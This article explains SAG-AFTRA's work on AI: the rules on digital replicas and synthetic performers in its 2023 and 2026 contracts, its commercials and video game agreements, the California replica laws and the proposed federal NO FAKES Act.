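# SAG-AFTRA and artificial intelligence: its contracts, its legislation and its support for California's SB 1047

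## The actors' union and how AI became its concern

SAG-AFTRA (the Screen Actors Guild–American Federation of Television and Radio Artists) is the American labour union for screen actors, broadcasters and recording artists. It took up artificial intelligence as a public cause at the end of 2022. In 2023 its film and television actors struck for almost four months, partly over AI, and won the first rules on AI copies of performers in the union's main studio contracts. The union has since campaigned for laws on such copies, and in September 2024 it also backed SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models.

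SAG-AFTRA has 160,000 members, including actors, broadcast journalists, DJs, singers, dancers, puppeteers, stunt performers and voiceover artists. It formed in 2012, when the Screen Actors Guild, first chartered in 1935, merged with the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists. In August of that year the new union affiliated directly with the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. According to *Summer 2026* (2026), an issue of SAG-AFTRA's magazine, the federation has 65 member unions and nearly 15 million workers.

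Much of the union's everyday work concerns minimum pay and residuals, the payments performers receive when their work is shown again. The union processes about 3.5 million residual cheques a year, and actors live on them between jobs. A digital copy that plays a scene in an actor's place could therefore cost the actor both the day's wage and the residuals.

The union's most important agreements are the TV/Theatrical contracts, which cover films, scripted television and streaming. It negotiates them with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services. In 2023 these included Amazon, Apple, Disney, NBCUniversal, Netflix, Paramount, Sony and Warner Bros. Discovery. Only some of the union's members work under these contracts. Fortune (2023) reported that about 60,000 film and television actors went on strike. News staff,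 for example, have separate agreements and kept working.

The actor Fran Drescher was president during the strike. Sean Astin, also an actor, won the presidency on 12 September 2025. According to the biography *Sean Astin* (2026), published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Astin sat on the negotiating committee in 2023, then joined the union's committee on government and public policy and testified to Congress about digital copies of performers. He later chaired the committee that negotiated the 2026 TV/Theatrical contracts, and in June 2026 the AFL-CIO's convention elected him a vice president of the federation. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the national executive director and chief negotiator, has served under both presidents. Largely the same people have therefore led the union's bargaining and its lobbying on AI.

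AI is one of several worries for the members. *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance* (Fuster, 2026) described many of them as struggling to pay their dues and qualify for health insurance while job opportunities decline.

### Digital replicas and synthetic performers

A digital replica is a digitally made copy of a real, identifiable person's voice or likeness. Hollywood was making them before the union had any contract language on them. For example, Disney+ used AI to recreate James Earl Jones's voice as Darth Vader for its *Obi-Wan Kenobi* series after Jones had stepped back from the part, according to TBI Vision's *US actors union SAG-AFTRA ‘reaffirms’ AI demands for studios*.

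SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the union's memorandum of agreement with the studios, defines two types of digital replica for principal performers, roughly the cast with speaking parts. An employment-based digital replica is one that the producer makes with digital technology, in connection with the performer's job on a production and with the performer's physical participation (a body scan, for instance). It must be intended to portray the performer in picture or sound that the performer never actually performed. In one of the memorandum's examples, a producer hires an actor for a single day in a film role that would once have taken a week or more, and the replica plays the other scenes.

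The condition about physical participation is outdated, because producers can now build a replica from the footage they shot for the film, without a scan. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists a clarification that a replica made without a scan still counts as employment-based and carries the same protections.

An independently created digital replica is one used in a production on which the performer did not work. It must give the clear impression of being an identifiable performer, and it must play a character, so a copy of an actor appearing as himself or herself does not count. For example, TBI Vision reported that the makers of the film *Finding Jack* had reached a deal with the estate of James Dean, who died in 1955, to put a digital Dean in the cast.

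The union's guide for members, *Digital Replicas 101*, describes this second type as a replica made without the performer's participation. That is usually the case, but the memorandum's definition depends instead on the performer having no job on the film in question. The talent agents' summary therefore gives the example of a replica that a performer has already had made and that a producer then wants to use. Background actors, or extras, have their own replica category.

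A synthetic performer, by contrast, is an AI-generated character that seems to be a human actor but copies no identifiable person and has no human voice actor. (The 2026 contracts shorten the term to "synthetic".) The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an "AI actress" whose possible signing by a Hollywood talent agency drew public condemnation from the union in September 2025. The union explained in a bulletin to members, *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024), that a digital character with a live actor's voice is not a synthetic performer, and that a character designed to resemble an actual performer is a digital replica, to which the replica rules apply.

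A digital replica and a synthetic performer may look the same on screen, and Crabtree-Ireland said in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that the two differ very little in what they can do. But a replica has a living performer or an estate behind it, whom the producer must ask and pay, while a synthetic performer has no such person. The union can bargain for consent and a daily rate when a studio copies one of its members, but it has no obvious claim when a studio invents a performer. An employer who wants to save money may prefer the invented one.

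According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), the employer owns all the material it creates from a performer's work on a film, including employment-based replicas. The union's leaders sometimes talk as if the performer owns the replica, but the performer's legal rights are to refuse and, in most cases, to receive further payment.

In a statement reproduced in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*, the union described the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood as a computer-generated character trained on the work of countless professionals, and spoke of "stolen performances". If that description is accurate, many performers contributed to the character. But none of them is recognisable in it, and the replica definitions require recognition, so the consent rules give those performers nothing to enforce. The union responded to this problem by making itself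 the party that a producer must notify and bargain with. As late as April 2024, it could not tell members who would be paid if it agreed to the use of a synthetic performer, and said its staff would work that out when a case arose.

### The path to the 2023 strike

According to its own timeline, SAG-AFTRA gave its first public presentation on AI at the Havana film festival in December 2022. It had a panel track at the CES technology show in January 2023 and gave a presentation to a meeting of the International Labour Organization in Geneva in February. In March the union helped found the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition with other parts of the entertainment industry, and made sure that the campaign's principles covered voice and likeness.

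None of this bound employers. The union took a step with more legal weight that March, when it announced that the right to digitally simulate a performer to create new performances was a mandatory subject of bargaining. Under American labour law, mandatory subjects concern wages, hours and working conditions. An employer must bargain over them with the union and may not bypass it by making deals with individual workers. In its magazine, *Spring 2023* (2023), SAG-AFTRA warned that any company that tried to bypass the union over replicas would be violating the National Labor Relations Act.

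The union's reading of the law served its own interests, but it was plausible, since a replica can do work for which the employer would otherwise pay wages. A star with a good lawyer can strike out a clause that hands over digital rights, but a newcomer who finds the same clause in a standard contract will probably sign it. If the rights had to go through collective bargaining first, the studios could not acquire them through individual contracts before the union had negotiated any terms.

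Bargaining with the AMPTP opened in June 2023. Members had already authorised a strike with 98% of the vote, and Hollywood's film and television writers had been on strike since May. The talks continued after the old contracts expired on 30 June but collapsed in mid-July, and the actors went on strike on 14 July. Actors and writers had not been on strike together since 1960.

The union had plenty to strike about besides AI, and how large a part AI played is open to interpretation. The union's timeline attributes the strike "in part" to the employers' position on AI. The negotiating committee's message to members, *An Important TV/Theatrical/Streaming Strike Update*, lists pay first among the disputes and AI second. The union wanted an 11% pay rise in the first year, and the studios offered 5%. Further down the list are a share of streaming revenue, which the studios had refused outright,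 and limits on pension and health contributions, which had not changed in 40 years.

But the proposal that caught the public's attention was about AI. At the press conference announcing the strike, Crabtree-Ireland said the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day, and then own the scan and use it "for the rest of eternity" in any project, without consent or further payment. SAG-AFTRA later printed the remark in its magazine. The strike update made the same accusation but put the payment at half a day's pay. It also said the studios wanted to change principal performers' dialogue and create new scenes with them without informed consent, and to train generative AI systems on performances without consent or compensation.

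The AMPTP called the claim about background actors false. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Hollywood actors say strike is a battle for workers' rights* (2023), it said that its current proposal let a company use a background actor's replica only in the film it had hired the actor for, and that any other use required consent. In a separate statement during the strike, the AMPTP accused the union of distorting the facts to build support for the walkout. It said it had explicitly confirmed to the union that the consent rule for later uses covered background actors as well as principals, and that the existing rules on how many background actors a production must hire would stay in force.

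These accounts contradict each other, and both come from parties trying to win a strike. The AMPTP defended its "current" proposal and had to confirm one point explicitly, so that point may have been unclear at first. An earlier draft could have been worse, or vague enough for each side to read it differently, but this is a guess that the public statements do not settle. The AMPTP's list of offered protections does not mention training.

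Whatever the proposal contained, productions had already body-scanned background actors on set. An NPR report that Michigan Public (2023) carried in August described some who were caught off guard by the scans and one who feared that AI would eventually "weed out" background actors altogether.

The two sides were closer on the principle than their public dispute suggested. The AMPTP accepted in its statement that using a performer's likeness to generate a new performance requires consent and compensation. They disagreed over what the consent had to specify, when a producer could ask for it, and which uses needed none. Talks resumed on 2 October, broke off on 11 October and restarted on 24 October. When the studios presented their "last, best and final offer" in early November, the union's negotiators replied that the two sides had still not agreed on several essential items, including AI,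 LAist reported.

The two sides reached a tentative deal on 8 November, and the strike ended just after midnight on 9 November. At 118 days, it was the longest actors' strike ever against the film and television studios. The deal included consent and payment rules for digital replicas. The union's national board approved it on 10 November and recommended that members do the same.

Members ratified the contract on 5 December, by 78.33% to 21.67% on a turnout of 38.15% (SAG-AFTRA, 2023), which means about 30% of eligible members voted yes. The vote was open to all members, 145,000 by Fortune's count, and well under half of them had been on strike, so the result doesn't show what the actors who work under these contracts thought of them. Nor does it show separately how many members supported the AI terms, because they voted yes or no on the whole contract. Some actors voiced concerns during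 the weeks of voting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members easily ratify new contract after actors' strike* (2023).

The union's work on AI has since left a record in contracts, in laws and bills, and in public letters and endorsements. The contracts show what employers conceded. The laws and bills include the proposed federal NO FAKES Act on digital replicas, and any bill that passed is evidence of what legislators were prepared to accept. The letters and endorsements, such as the union's support for SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks, are evidence of what the union was willing to say. None of these documents can establish on its own that a studio obeyed a rule, or that a politician acted because the union asked.

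## What the contracts require

The AI terms in the 2023 TV/Theatrical contracts, which ended the strike, took effect about three months after members ratified them. They regulate replicas but do not ban them. SAG-AFTRA accepts, at the start of the AI section in its memorandum, that producers have long used digital technology to copy and alter performers and may continue to do so "consistent with their historical practices".

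Some members had campaigned on the picket lines for a ban on AI. In its *FAQs on AI*, written for members who were unhappy or unsure about the deal, SAG-AFTRA replied that federal labour law limits the subjects on which it can insist, and that AI is only partly among them. It also warned that a ban could have unintended consequences, because the union has no control over companies that have not signed its contracts.

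### Consent

A producer must give a performer at least 48 hours' notice of a scan, or notice at the time of hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away. The consent clause must stand out from the rest of the contract, and the performer must sign or initial it separately. Bold type alone is not enough, according to the FAQ. The union says that before 2023, producers put such clauses in the fine print and sent actors to be scanned when they were already on set.

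A performer who declines the scan may still lose the job. The FAQ acknowledges this ("The short answer is yes") but says producers could always refuse to hire someone, and already made scans a condition of work but were less open about it. That account is fair. Performers now find out before they commit, which helps, but the contract gives them no extra power to refuse. The 2026 contract adds a small check by requiring a producer to have an "articulable business reason" for requesting a scan, though the producer doesn't have to disclose it without being asked.

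Using the replica requires consent too, and the producer must supply a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. (California's AB 2602 later applied a similar test to replica clauses in individual contracts.) Members asked whether the word "reasonably" would let producers give vague descriptions. The union said it was confident that an arbitrator would require a specific one, but the AI section has no model wording to compare a description against.

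The producer cannot get blanket consent to reuse the replica. For each additional film, it must describe the intended use, bargain over the pay and get consent when it has that use in mind, rather than when it first hires the performer. The one exception is for linked projects such as a trilogy, where a performer can agree to all the films at the outset. The producer must describe the use in each film and employ the performer on the later ones, unless the performer has died by the time those films start production. Consent lasts beyond death unless the performer limited it. If the performer died without consenting, the producer must ask the estate for consent, or the union if nobody can find a representative.

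Several uses need no consent. The broadest exception covers footage that stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". The 2023 text did not specify which script, so a producer could in principle have rewritten a scene after the shoot and then altered the performance to match. Under the 2026 contract, according to the Association of Talent Agents' summary, only a script that the performer had received by the last day of performing the scene counts.

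Ordinary editing is also exempt, including changes to timing, continuity, wardrobe and sound. Most of these changes are harmless, such as replacing dialogue about a plane crash so that airlines can show the film, which is one of the memorandum's examples. But the list also includes "an adjustment in dialogue", with no limit on its size, and a few changed words can matter a good deal to the actor who appears to speak them.

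The exception for uses that the First Amendment protects as free speech covers satire, criticism, docudramas and biographical works, among others. It applies only to independently created replicas and to synthetic performers built with a named actor's features, so a studio that scans an actor it has hired cannot rely on it.

### Pay

When a replica plays scenes that the performer would otherwise have played in person, the producer estimates how many shooting days the performer would have needed and pays for those days at the performer's own daily rate or the minimum, whichever is higher. The Association of Talent Agents' *SAG-AFTRA Theatrical Wage Table* (2026) lists the minimum for a day performer as $1,283 from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027. If the scenes would have taken three days, an actor on the minimum earns $3,849, and one who normally gets $2,000 a day earns $6,000. Both also receive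 residuals if the scenes stay in the finished film and would have earned residuals had the actor played them in person.

But the performer earns nothing extra if an existing fee would have covered the days. The memorandum's example is an actor with a major role in a one-hour television programme, who works for three days while the replica does the equivalent of another three. The AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) list a minimum fee of $11,290 for such a role, based on eight days' work. That fee covers all six days, so the producer pays nothing extra for the replica's work. The actor earns the same as for six days on set but works only three.

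Under these rules, producers pay heavily to use replicas of some actors and nothing extra for others. A producer who hires an actor at the minimum for one day and uses a replica for three more owes $5,132. Hiring the actor for a full week would cost less in wages, since the weekly minimum is $4,456. If the actor is on a large flat fee for the whole film (Schedule F), the replica costs nothing extra. The producer also pays nothing for a replica used in a scene that the actor also played in person, for instance to move someone from the front seat of a car to the back.

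The weak point is that the producer estimates the number of days. It must do so in good faith and use objective criteria, but the actor was not on set and has no call sheet to check the figure against. The estimate also leaves out overtime, meal breaks and rest periods, so the actor doesn't get the extra pay for a replica that a long day of work in person would bring.

Background actors get less, earning one day's pay, currently $231, for a scan on a day when they are not otherwise working. According to SAG-AFTRA's guide for members, this payment also covers use of the replica in the same film. In July 2023, the union accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors for one day's pay and keep perpetual rights to the replicas. The contract's terms resemble that deal, except that use in another film requires new consent and at least another day's pay. A producer may not use replicas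 to avoid hiring the background actors that the contract requires for a scene. If the replica plays a principal part, the background actor receives a principal's minimum pay.

In the 2023 text, the rules on using replicas do not apply when the replica does something that would seriously endanger a human being, and the rules on synthetic performers do not apply to non-human characters. During the ratification vote, one of LAist's interviewees was particularly worried about stunt performers and actors who play creatures, and these exclusions give some grounds for that worry.

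### Commercials and video games in 2025

The union's 2025 commercials contract, agreed with the advertising industry's Joint Policy Committee, runs for three years from 1 April 2025. It keeps the 48-hour notice and the consent rule, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Using a replica to generate a performance costs the advertiser one and a half session fees (a session fee is the basic payment for a day's work on an advert), plus the usual fees for holding and running the commercial, according to SAG-AFTRA's announcement. This is a higher rate than in film, where the payment for a replica is a single day's rate for each day of work it replaces.

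The union also announced that the commercials contract removes the economic advantage of using synthetic performers and bars advertisers from training AI on performers' data without consent. The union has not won either term from the film studios.

The video game agreement followed a strike by performers that began on 26 July 2024, mainly over AI. The union suspended the strike on 11 June 2025 after reaching a tentative deal, which members ratified in July. Under the agreement, game companies must get a performer's consent for a replica, disclose how they plan to use it, pay for the performance it generates, and report on its use. Performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike.

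The usage reports matter more in games than in films because a game, unlike a finished film, can keep generating new lines for years after the actor has left the studio. Without a report, the actor may not know how many lines the game has generated.

### The 2026 studio contract

Talks on the next TV/Theatrical contracts opened in February 2026 and produced a deal on 2 May without a strike. Members approved it by 91.42% to 8.58%, with 19.25% returning ballots, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members ‘Overwhelmingly Approve’ 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Contract Agreement* (2026). Turnout was about half the 2023 figure, and about 18% of eligible members voted yes. As in 2023, members voted on the whole package, which this time included a merger of two pension plans.

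Besides the clarification about replicas made without a scan, the new contract changes several of the 2023 rules on replicas:

| Subject | 2023 terms | 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for an independently created replica | Negotiable, with no minimum | At least the day performer rate, plus residuals where a live actor would get them |
| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed, for productions that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027 |
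| Use during a strike | Allowed within the limits of consent given before the strike | Barred where the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |
| Transfer of a replica to another company | No specific rule | The first producer stays responsible unless the union approves the new owner, which must accept the replica rules in writing |
| Storage | No specific rule | Access only for people with a business need, and reasonable security |

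The strike rule matters most to the union as an institution, since a studio that can keep shooting with replicas has less reason to settle. In its 2024 bulletin to members, *A.I. Digital Replicas*, SAG-AFTRA acknowledged this gap but insisted it would not weaken a strike. Two years later, the union evidently thought the gap was worth closing. Uses that need no consent, such as routine editing, are still allowed during a strike.

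The dubbing rule removes an exemption that the union had conceded. In 2023 the union defended the exemption by saying that its contracts already permitted dubbing. They did permit dubbing in general, but this defense did not address the concern that AI can now make an actor appear to speak fluent Korean in his or her own voice. Productions that begin shooting before July 2027 keep the exemption.

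### Synthetics and the "Tilly tax"

The 2023 contract required producers to bargain with the union over synthetic performers, but only about "appropriate consideration, if any", which allowed for no payment.

Before the 2026 talks, observers expected the union to propose a "Tilly tax", named after the AI character Tilly Norwood. A production that used a synthetic performer would pay into a fund what it would have paid a union member for the part, which would remove the saving on wages. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical. But the charge would have cost the studios nothing if they had no plans to use synthetics. More likely, they did not want to fix a price before knowing what the technology would be worth to them.

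Producers instead agreed that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. If a producer wants a synthetic for a fall that would kill a stunt performer, for example, the union can reply that a replica of a real actor could take the same fall, and that the actor would be paid for it. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that this comparison narrows the use of synthetics "in a very significant way".

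The contract does not define "significant additional value". RedShark News' *No more strikes?* reported that critics inside the union found the phrase too vague to hold up and expected studios to test it. Crabtree-Ireland replied that the vagueness also deters companies, because they risk an arbitrator later disagreeing with them. He also expected bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is awkward for a production that has already booked stages and crew.

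The deterrent has some force while nobody knows how arbitrators will rule, but the first few rulings could remove much of it, whichever side they favor. One obvious question for arbitrators is whether saving money counts as adding value. A studio might argue that a cheap synthetic performer adds value because the savings pay for better effects elsewhere in the film. The union would answer that the rule exists to prevent studios from cutting their wage bill this way. The summary of the contract does not specify whether such savings count.

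The union now has a stronger remedy than before if a producer breaks these commitments. It may go to arbitration and seek damages beyond what a human actor would have earned. If damages were limited to that amount, a producer who broke the commitments would owe no more than the wage it had tried to avoid.

### Training on performances

Neither studio contract stops a company from training AI on members' performances. In 2023 the studios promised only to meet the union regularly and discuss payment, "if any", for training aimed at creating synthetic performers. The union told members in its FAQ that it could not win a ban in that round, that the writers and directors had not won one either, and that the legal question was before the courts. It also said that it kept the right to argue that such training was unlawful, although the contract does not mention that right.

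The 2026 contract adds a requirement that producers notify the union when they license performances to an unaffiliated company, for payment, to train a generative AI system that is commercially available to the public. The union can then ask for a meeting about the licence, including any payment to performers. The clause does not require notice from a studio that trains an in-house model or licenses footage to a sister company, and it does not cover AI developers who take films without a licence. It gives performers no veto and no guaranteed share of the money.

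This is the weakest part of the deal, and it will last until the contract expires on 30 June 2030. RedShark News reported that the union cannot strike over AI before then, and that critics objected to a four-year term, instead of the usual three, because the technology is changing so fast. The AMPTP had made a longer period of labour peace its top priority. In a statement to Screen Daily, it praised the union's "genuine commitment to partnership" and said the deals supported the industry's long-term stability.

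Sean Astin said the deal put the union "in the vanguard" of what any industry wants to achieve on AI. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer quoted by TheWrap, made a better argument for it, which is that bargaining over each synthetic performer lets the two sides work out rules on real projects as the technology develops. That doesn't help with training, where the union can only ask for a discussion. The 2023 contract's definition of a replica assumed a physical scan and needed fixing in under three years.

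### Enforcement

A performer or the union can take a breach of the AI rules to arbitration, but under the 2023 terms an arbitrator can award only money. An arbitrator could make a studio pay for using a replica without consent, but could not order the studio to cut the scene.

Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a breach. The 2023 contract entitles the union to meet each producer twice a year to discuss its use of generative AI, but the meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements, so the public learns little from them. The union had also talked to companies that offer to track replicas, though according to the FAQ, many of them had lacked a viable business model until recently. The union told members that it considered older contract clauses claiming rights to a performer's "simulated likeness" to be void, but that it had no arbitration decisions to support this view.

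SAG-AFTRA's best-known enforcement action relied on labour law. On 19 May 2025, during the video game strike, the union filed an unfair labour practice charge against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Epic Games, over an AI-generated Darth Vader voice in *Fortnite*. According to National Law Review's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025), the union alleged that the company had changed the terms of employment without notifying the union or bargaining with it. Such a charge is an accusation that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for union disputes, then investigates.

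James Earl Jones had agreed before his death to let the company Respeecher use his archived recordings in this way, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. In its statement on the charge, SAG-AFTRA welcomed the right of members and their estates to control such uses. It complained instead on behalf of the actors who had previously imitated Vader's voice in games and whose work the AI replaced.

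The charge goes further than the replica rules in the studio contracts, which protect the person copied. If the union's argument is right, an employer with the star's full permission may still have to negotiate with the union, because the copy takes work from someone else. Epic extended the technology in April 2026 with a feature that lets *Fortnite* creators add their own talking AI characters.

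## The laws the union has sought

SAG-AFTRA could bring its charge over the AI Darth Vader because it already bargained with the company behind the voice. It does not bargain with most people who might copy a performer. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that during the ratification vote in late 2023, someone posted a deepfake video online in which he appeared to urge members to reject the deal he had just negotiated. The consent rules in the studio contracts did not help him, because neither the video's maker nor the platforms that carried it had signed those contracts.

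A statute can bind anyone, including platforms and AI companies, whether or not they have signed a union contract. It also covers performers outside the union, which matters to members too. If a non-union producer can get the right to digitally replicate an actor for free because the actor didn't read the contract, union actors have to compete with the replicas.

### State laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on replicas at the union's Los Angeles headquarters in September 2024, while he was still deciding what to do about SB 1047.

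AB 2602 concerns contracts with living people. It makes a replica clause unenforceable only if three conditions are all met. The clause must let an employer use a replica for work the person would otherwise have done in person, it must lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the person must have had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose contract deals with replicas.

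If a voice actor with no lawyer signs a non-union contract that allows a game company to use her digital voice "for any purpose", the company cannot rely on that clause for new performances, although the rest of the contract stands. The same clause would be enforceable, however vague about uses, if a lawyer had negotiated it and she had signed clearly stated terms. The law removes the company's claim that she consented, but it imposes no fines and provides no damages, which she would have to seek under another law.

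AB 1836 requires anyone who makes or distributes a digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film, programme or sound recording to get the estate's consent for 70 years after the death. Heirs in California already controlled the use of a dead celebrity's likeness in products and advertising, but films and other expressive works were largely exempt. Anyone who uses a replica without consent owes the greater of $10,000 or the actual damages. News, satire and documentaries are among the exceptions. The law only protects people whose identity had commercial value when they died or because of their death, so the family of an unknown background actor may have no claim.

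SB 683, which Newsom signed in October 2025, lets people ask a court for an immediate order against anyone using their likeness commercially without their consent. The court can require the user to stop within two business days.

New York enacted two laws in December 2025. One requires the consent of heirs or executors for commercial uses of a dead person's likeness. The other requires advertisers to disclose that an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. California followed in September 2026 with its own law on disclosing synthetic performers in advertisements. These disclosure laws cover invented performers, which replica laws do not, but they require no payment, so an advertiser can still use a labeled synthetic performer instead of hiring an actor.

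The union has also backed AB 412, a California bill that would make developers of generative AI document the copyrighted works they train on and tell copyright owners who ask whether their work was used. Studios usually own the copyright in films, so most actors would gain little from the bill directly. The Assembly passed it in June 2025, but the Senate did not act on it that year, which left it until the end of August 2026 to pass.

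### The right in the NO FAKES Act

No federal law gives Americans a general right over their own voice and likeness, and state laws differ. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over replicas of a person's voice and likeness. The current text is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which the Senate Judiciary Committee amended and approved in June.

The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. The definition covers material the person never performed and performances whose "fundamental character" has been materially altered. Everyone, famous or not, would have the right to authorise the use of a digital replica of themselves.

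The right to control one's digital replica would be a property right, but a person could not sell it outright while alive, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. The person could only license it, for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document that described the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. A minor's licence could last up to five years, would need a court's approval and would end at 18. A film that already contained the replica could stay in circulation after the licence expired.

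An earlier version allowed an "authorized representative" to sign for a living adult. The legal scholar Jennifer Rothman had criticised this because a manager or record company might license a performer's replica without the performer's direct agreement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, which Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn proposed, requires the individual's own signature.

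None of these limits apply to a licence under a union contract that addresses replicas, so a studio working under the TV/Theatrical contracts would follow the union's consent rules instead, with no ten-year cap. AB 2602 has a similar exemption. Both laws most benefit performers who have no union contract, and they leave the union free to negotiate its own terms for those who do.

The right would last for ten years after death. The heirs could then renew it in five-year periods, up to a total of 70 years, if they showed that the person's voice or likeness was still in authorised public use. The committee's amendment made this easy for film actors' heirs by counting a film or recording that is still on sale. James Earl Jones died in 2024, so his heirs could keep the right until 2094 if *Star Wars* stays on sale and they file the paperwork. James Dean's estate would get nothing, because the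 70 years ran out in 2025.

### Who could be liable

The law would prohibit making an unauthorised replica available to the public, but not making one and keeping it private. It would also prohibit distributing a product or service that is primarily designed to copy specific people without authorisation, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose.

Under this test, a company that sells a general-purpose AI tool, such as a video generator, is not liable just because a customer uses it to copy an actor, unless the tool itself meets the description above. Individuals, and companies that are not online services, are liable only if they know that the replica is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out. Even then, they can escape liability by removing the replica as soon as feasible after they learn the facts.

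The injured person could claim actual losses plus the profits from the replica, or the following amounts if they are higher:

| Who is liable | Damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

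A careless platform would reach the maximum after 150 transmissions, which a popular clip can get in seconds. Courts could add punitive damages for malicious or knowing violations. They could also order the defendant to stop using the replica, which an arbitrator under the 2023 studio contract could not do.

The bill offers little protection against synthetic performers. It exempts a "purely coincidental" resemblance to someone who is not publicly recognised or whose likeness has no commercial value. A struggling actor would probably have no case if an AI company generated a new face that happened to look like them, though a star might.

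### Notice and takedown

Platforms that host user uploads, such as YouTube, would have duties only after a person, or someone authorised to act for that person, sent a notice identifying the replica and stating a good-faith belief that it is unauthorised and that no exception applies. They would not have to search for replicas themselves. The union could send notices for members who authorised it to.

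The platform must then remove the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. It must also remove later uploads that match the material's "digital fingerprint", a code computed from the file. If it does so, the safe harbor protects it from liability. The platform could not rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most claims over users' posts, because the bill counts as an intellectual property law, which Section 230 does not cover.

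An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. It must carry a physical signature that a notary has witnessed in person, while the original complaint needs only an electronic signature. The platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days if nobody has sued, but it doesn't have to.

### The free-speech objections

The bill exempts replicas in news and sports coverage, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as documentary or biographical portrayals that are not presented as authentic recordings. It also exempts fleeting uses, but none of these exemptions covers sexually explicit material.

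They have not satisfied the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The group's *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) argued that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The group has long warned that notice-and-takedown systems encourage platforms to remove lawful speech and small platforms struggle to pay for the systems they need to comply.

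Suppose a comedian posts a convincing fake of a senator as satire, and the senator's staff send a notice. The platform can remove the video at no cost, but if it leaves the video up and a court later decides that it was not satire, the platform could owe at least $25,000 in damages. The comedian can submit a notarized complaint, but the platform has no duty to restore the video. A fingerprint match also cannot distinguish someone who reposts a fake to deceive people from someone who reposts it to expose the deception.

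The sponsors of the NO FAKES Act have changed the bill in response to criticism. The May 2026 revision added a counter-notice and an exemption for libraries (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026). A notice that knowingly misrepresents the facts carries a penalty of at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. The penalty should deter senders from filing such notices, although it applies only if someone sues them.

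The bill also limits a platform's liability to actual damages if the platform reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. This limit doesn't cover a platform that knew the material was a replica but reasonably believed it was parody. The bill therefore protects comedians fairly well in court but rather poorly on platforms, which will usually make the decision that matters.

Platforms have also won some concessions. The committee's amendment defines user-uploaded material to exclude content that players generate or customise inside a video game. This matters to performers because games such as *Fortnite* now let creators add talking AI characters.

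### From the 2023 draft to the Senate floor

Coons, Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar and Thom Tillis, two Democrats and two Republicans, published a discussion draft of the NO FAKES Act in October 2023, during the actors' strike. They introduced a bill in July 2024 and another in April 2025, but neither came to a vote. The version of 20 May 2026 was the fourth in about three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, and it has a companion bill in the House of Representatives.

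Between the third version and the fourth, a dispute over OpenAI's video generator and social app, Sora 2, gave the union a useful example. Soon after its release on 30 September 2025, users were making videos with the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. Cranston raised this with SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and talent agency representatives issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards against copying people who had not opted in. Sean Astin used the occasion to call for the NO FAKES Act, and OpenAI repeated its support for the bill.

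The episode shows that the union can get a quick response from a company with which it has no contract, at least when the victim is famous. It is a weaker argument for the bill than the union claimed, because OpenAI voluntarily promised more than the bill would have required. Sora 2 could generate videos of almost anything, so OpenAI would probably not have been liable under the bill for supplying it. Cranston could have demanded that OpenAI remove videos, and identical copies of them, from the app, but the bill would not have required OpenAI to stop the model from generating new ones.

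The union's open letter supporting the bill drew more than 16,000 signatures in June 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026) reported two days before the committee vote. If every signatory were a member, that would be about a tenth of the union. The letter can't explain why the bill had got as far as a committee vote, because sixteen senators, eight from each party, had already put their names to the bill in May.

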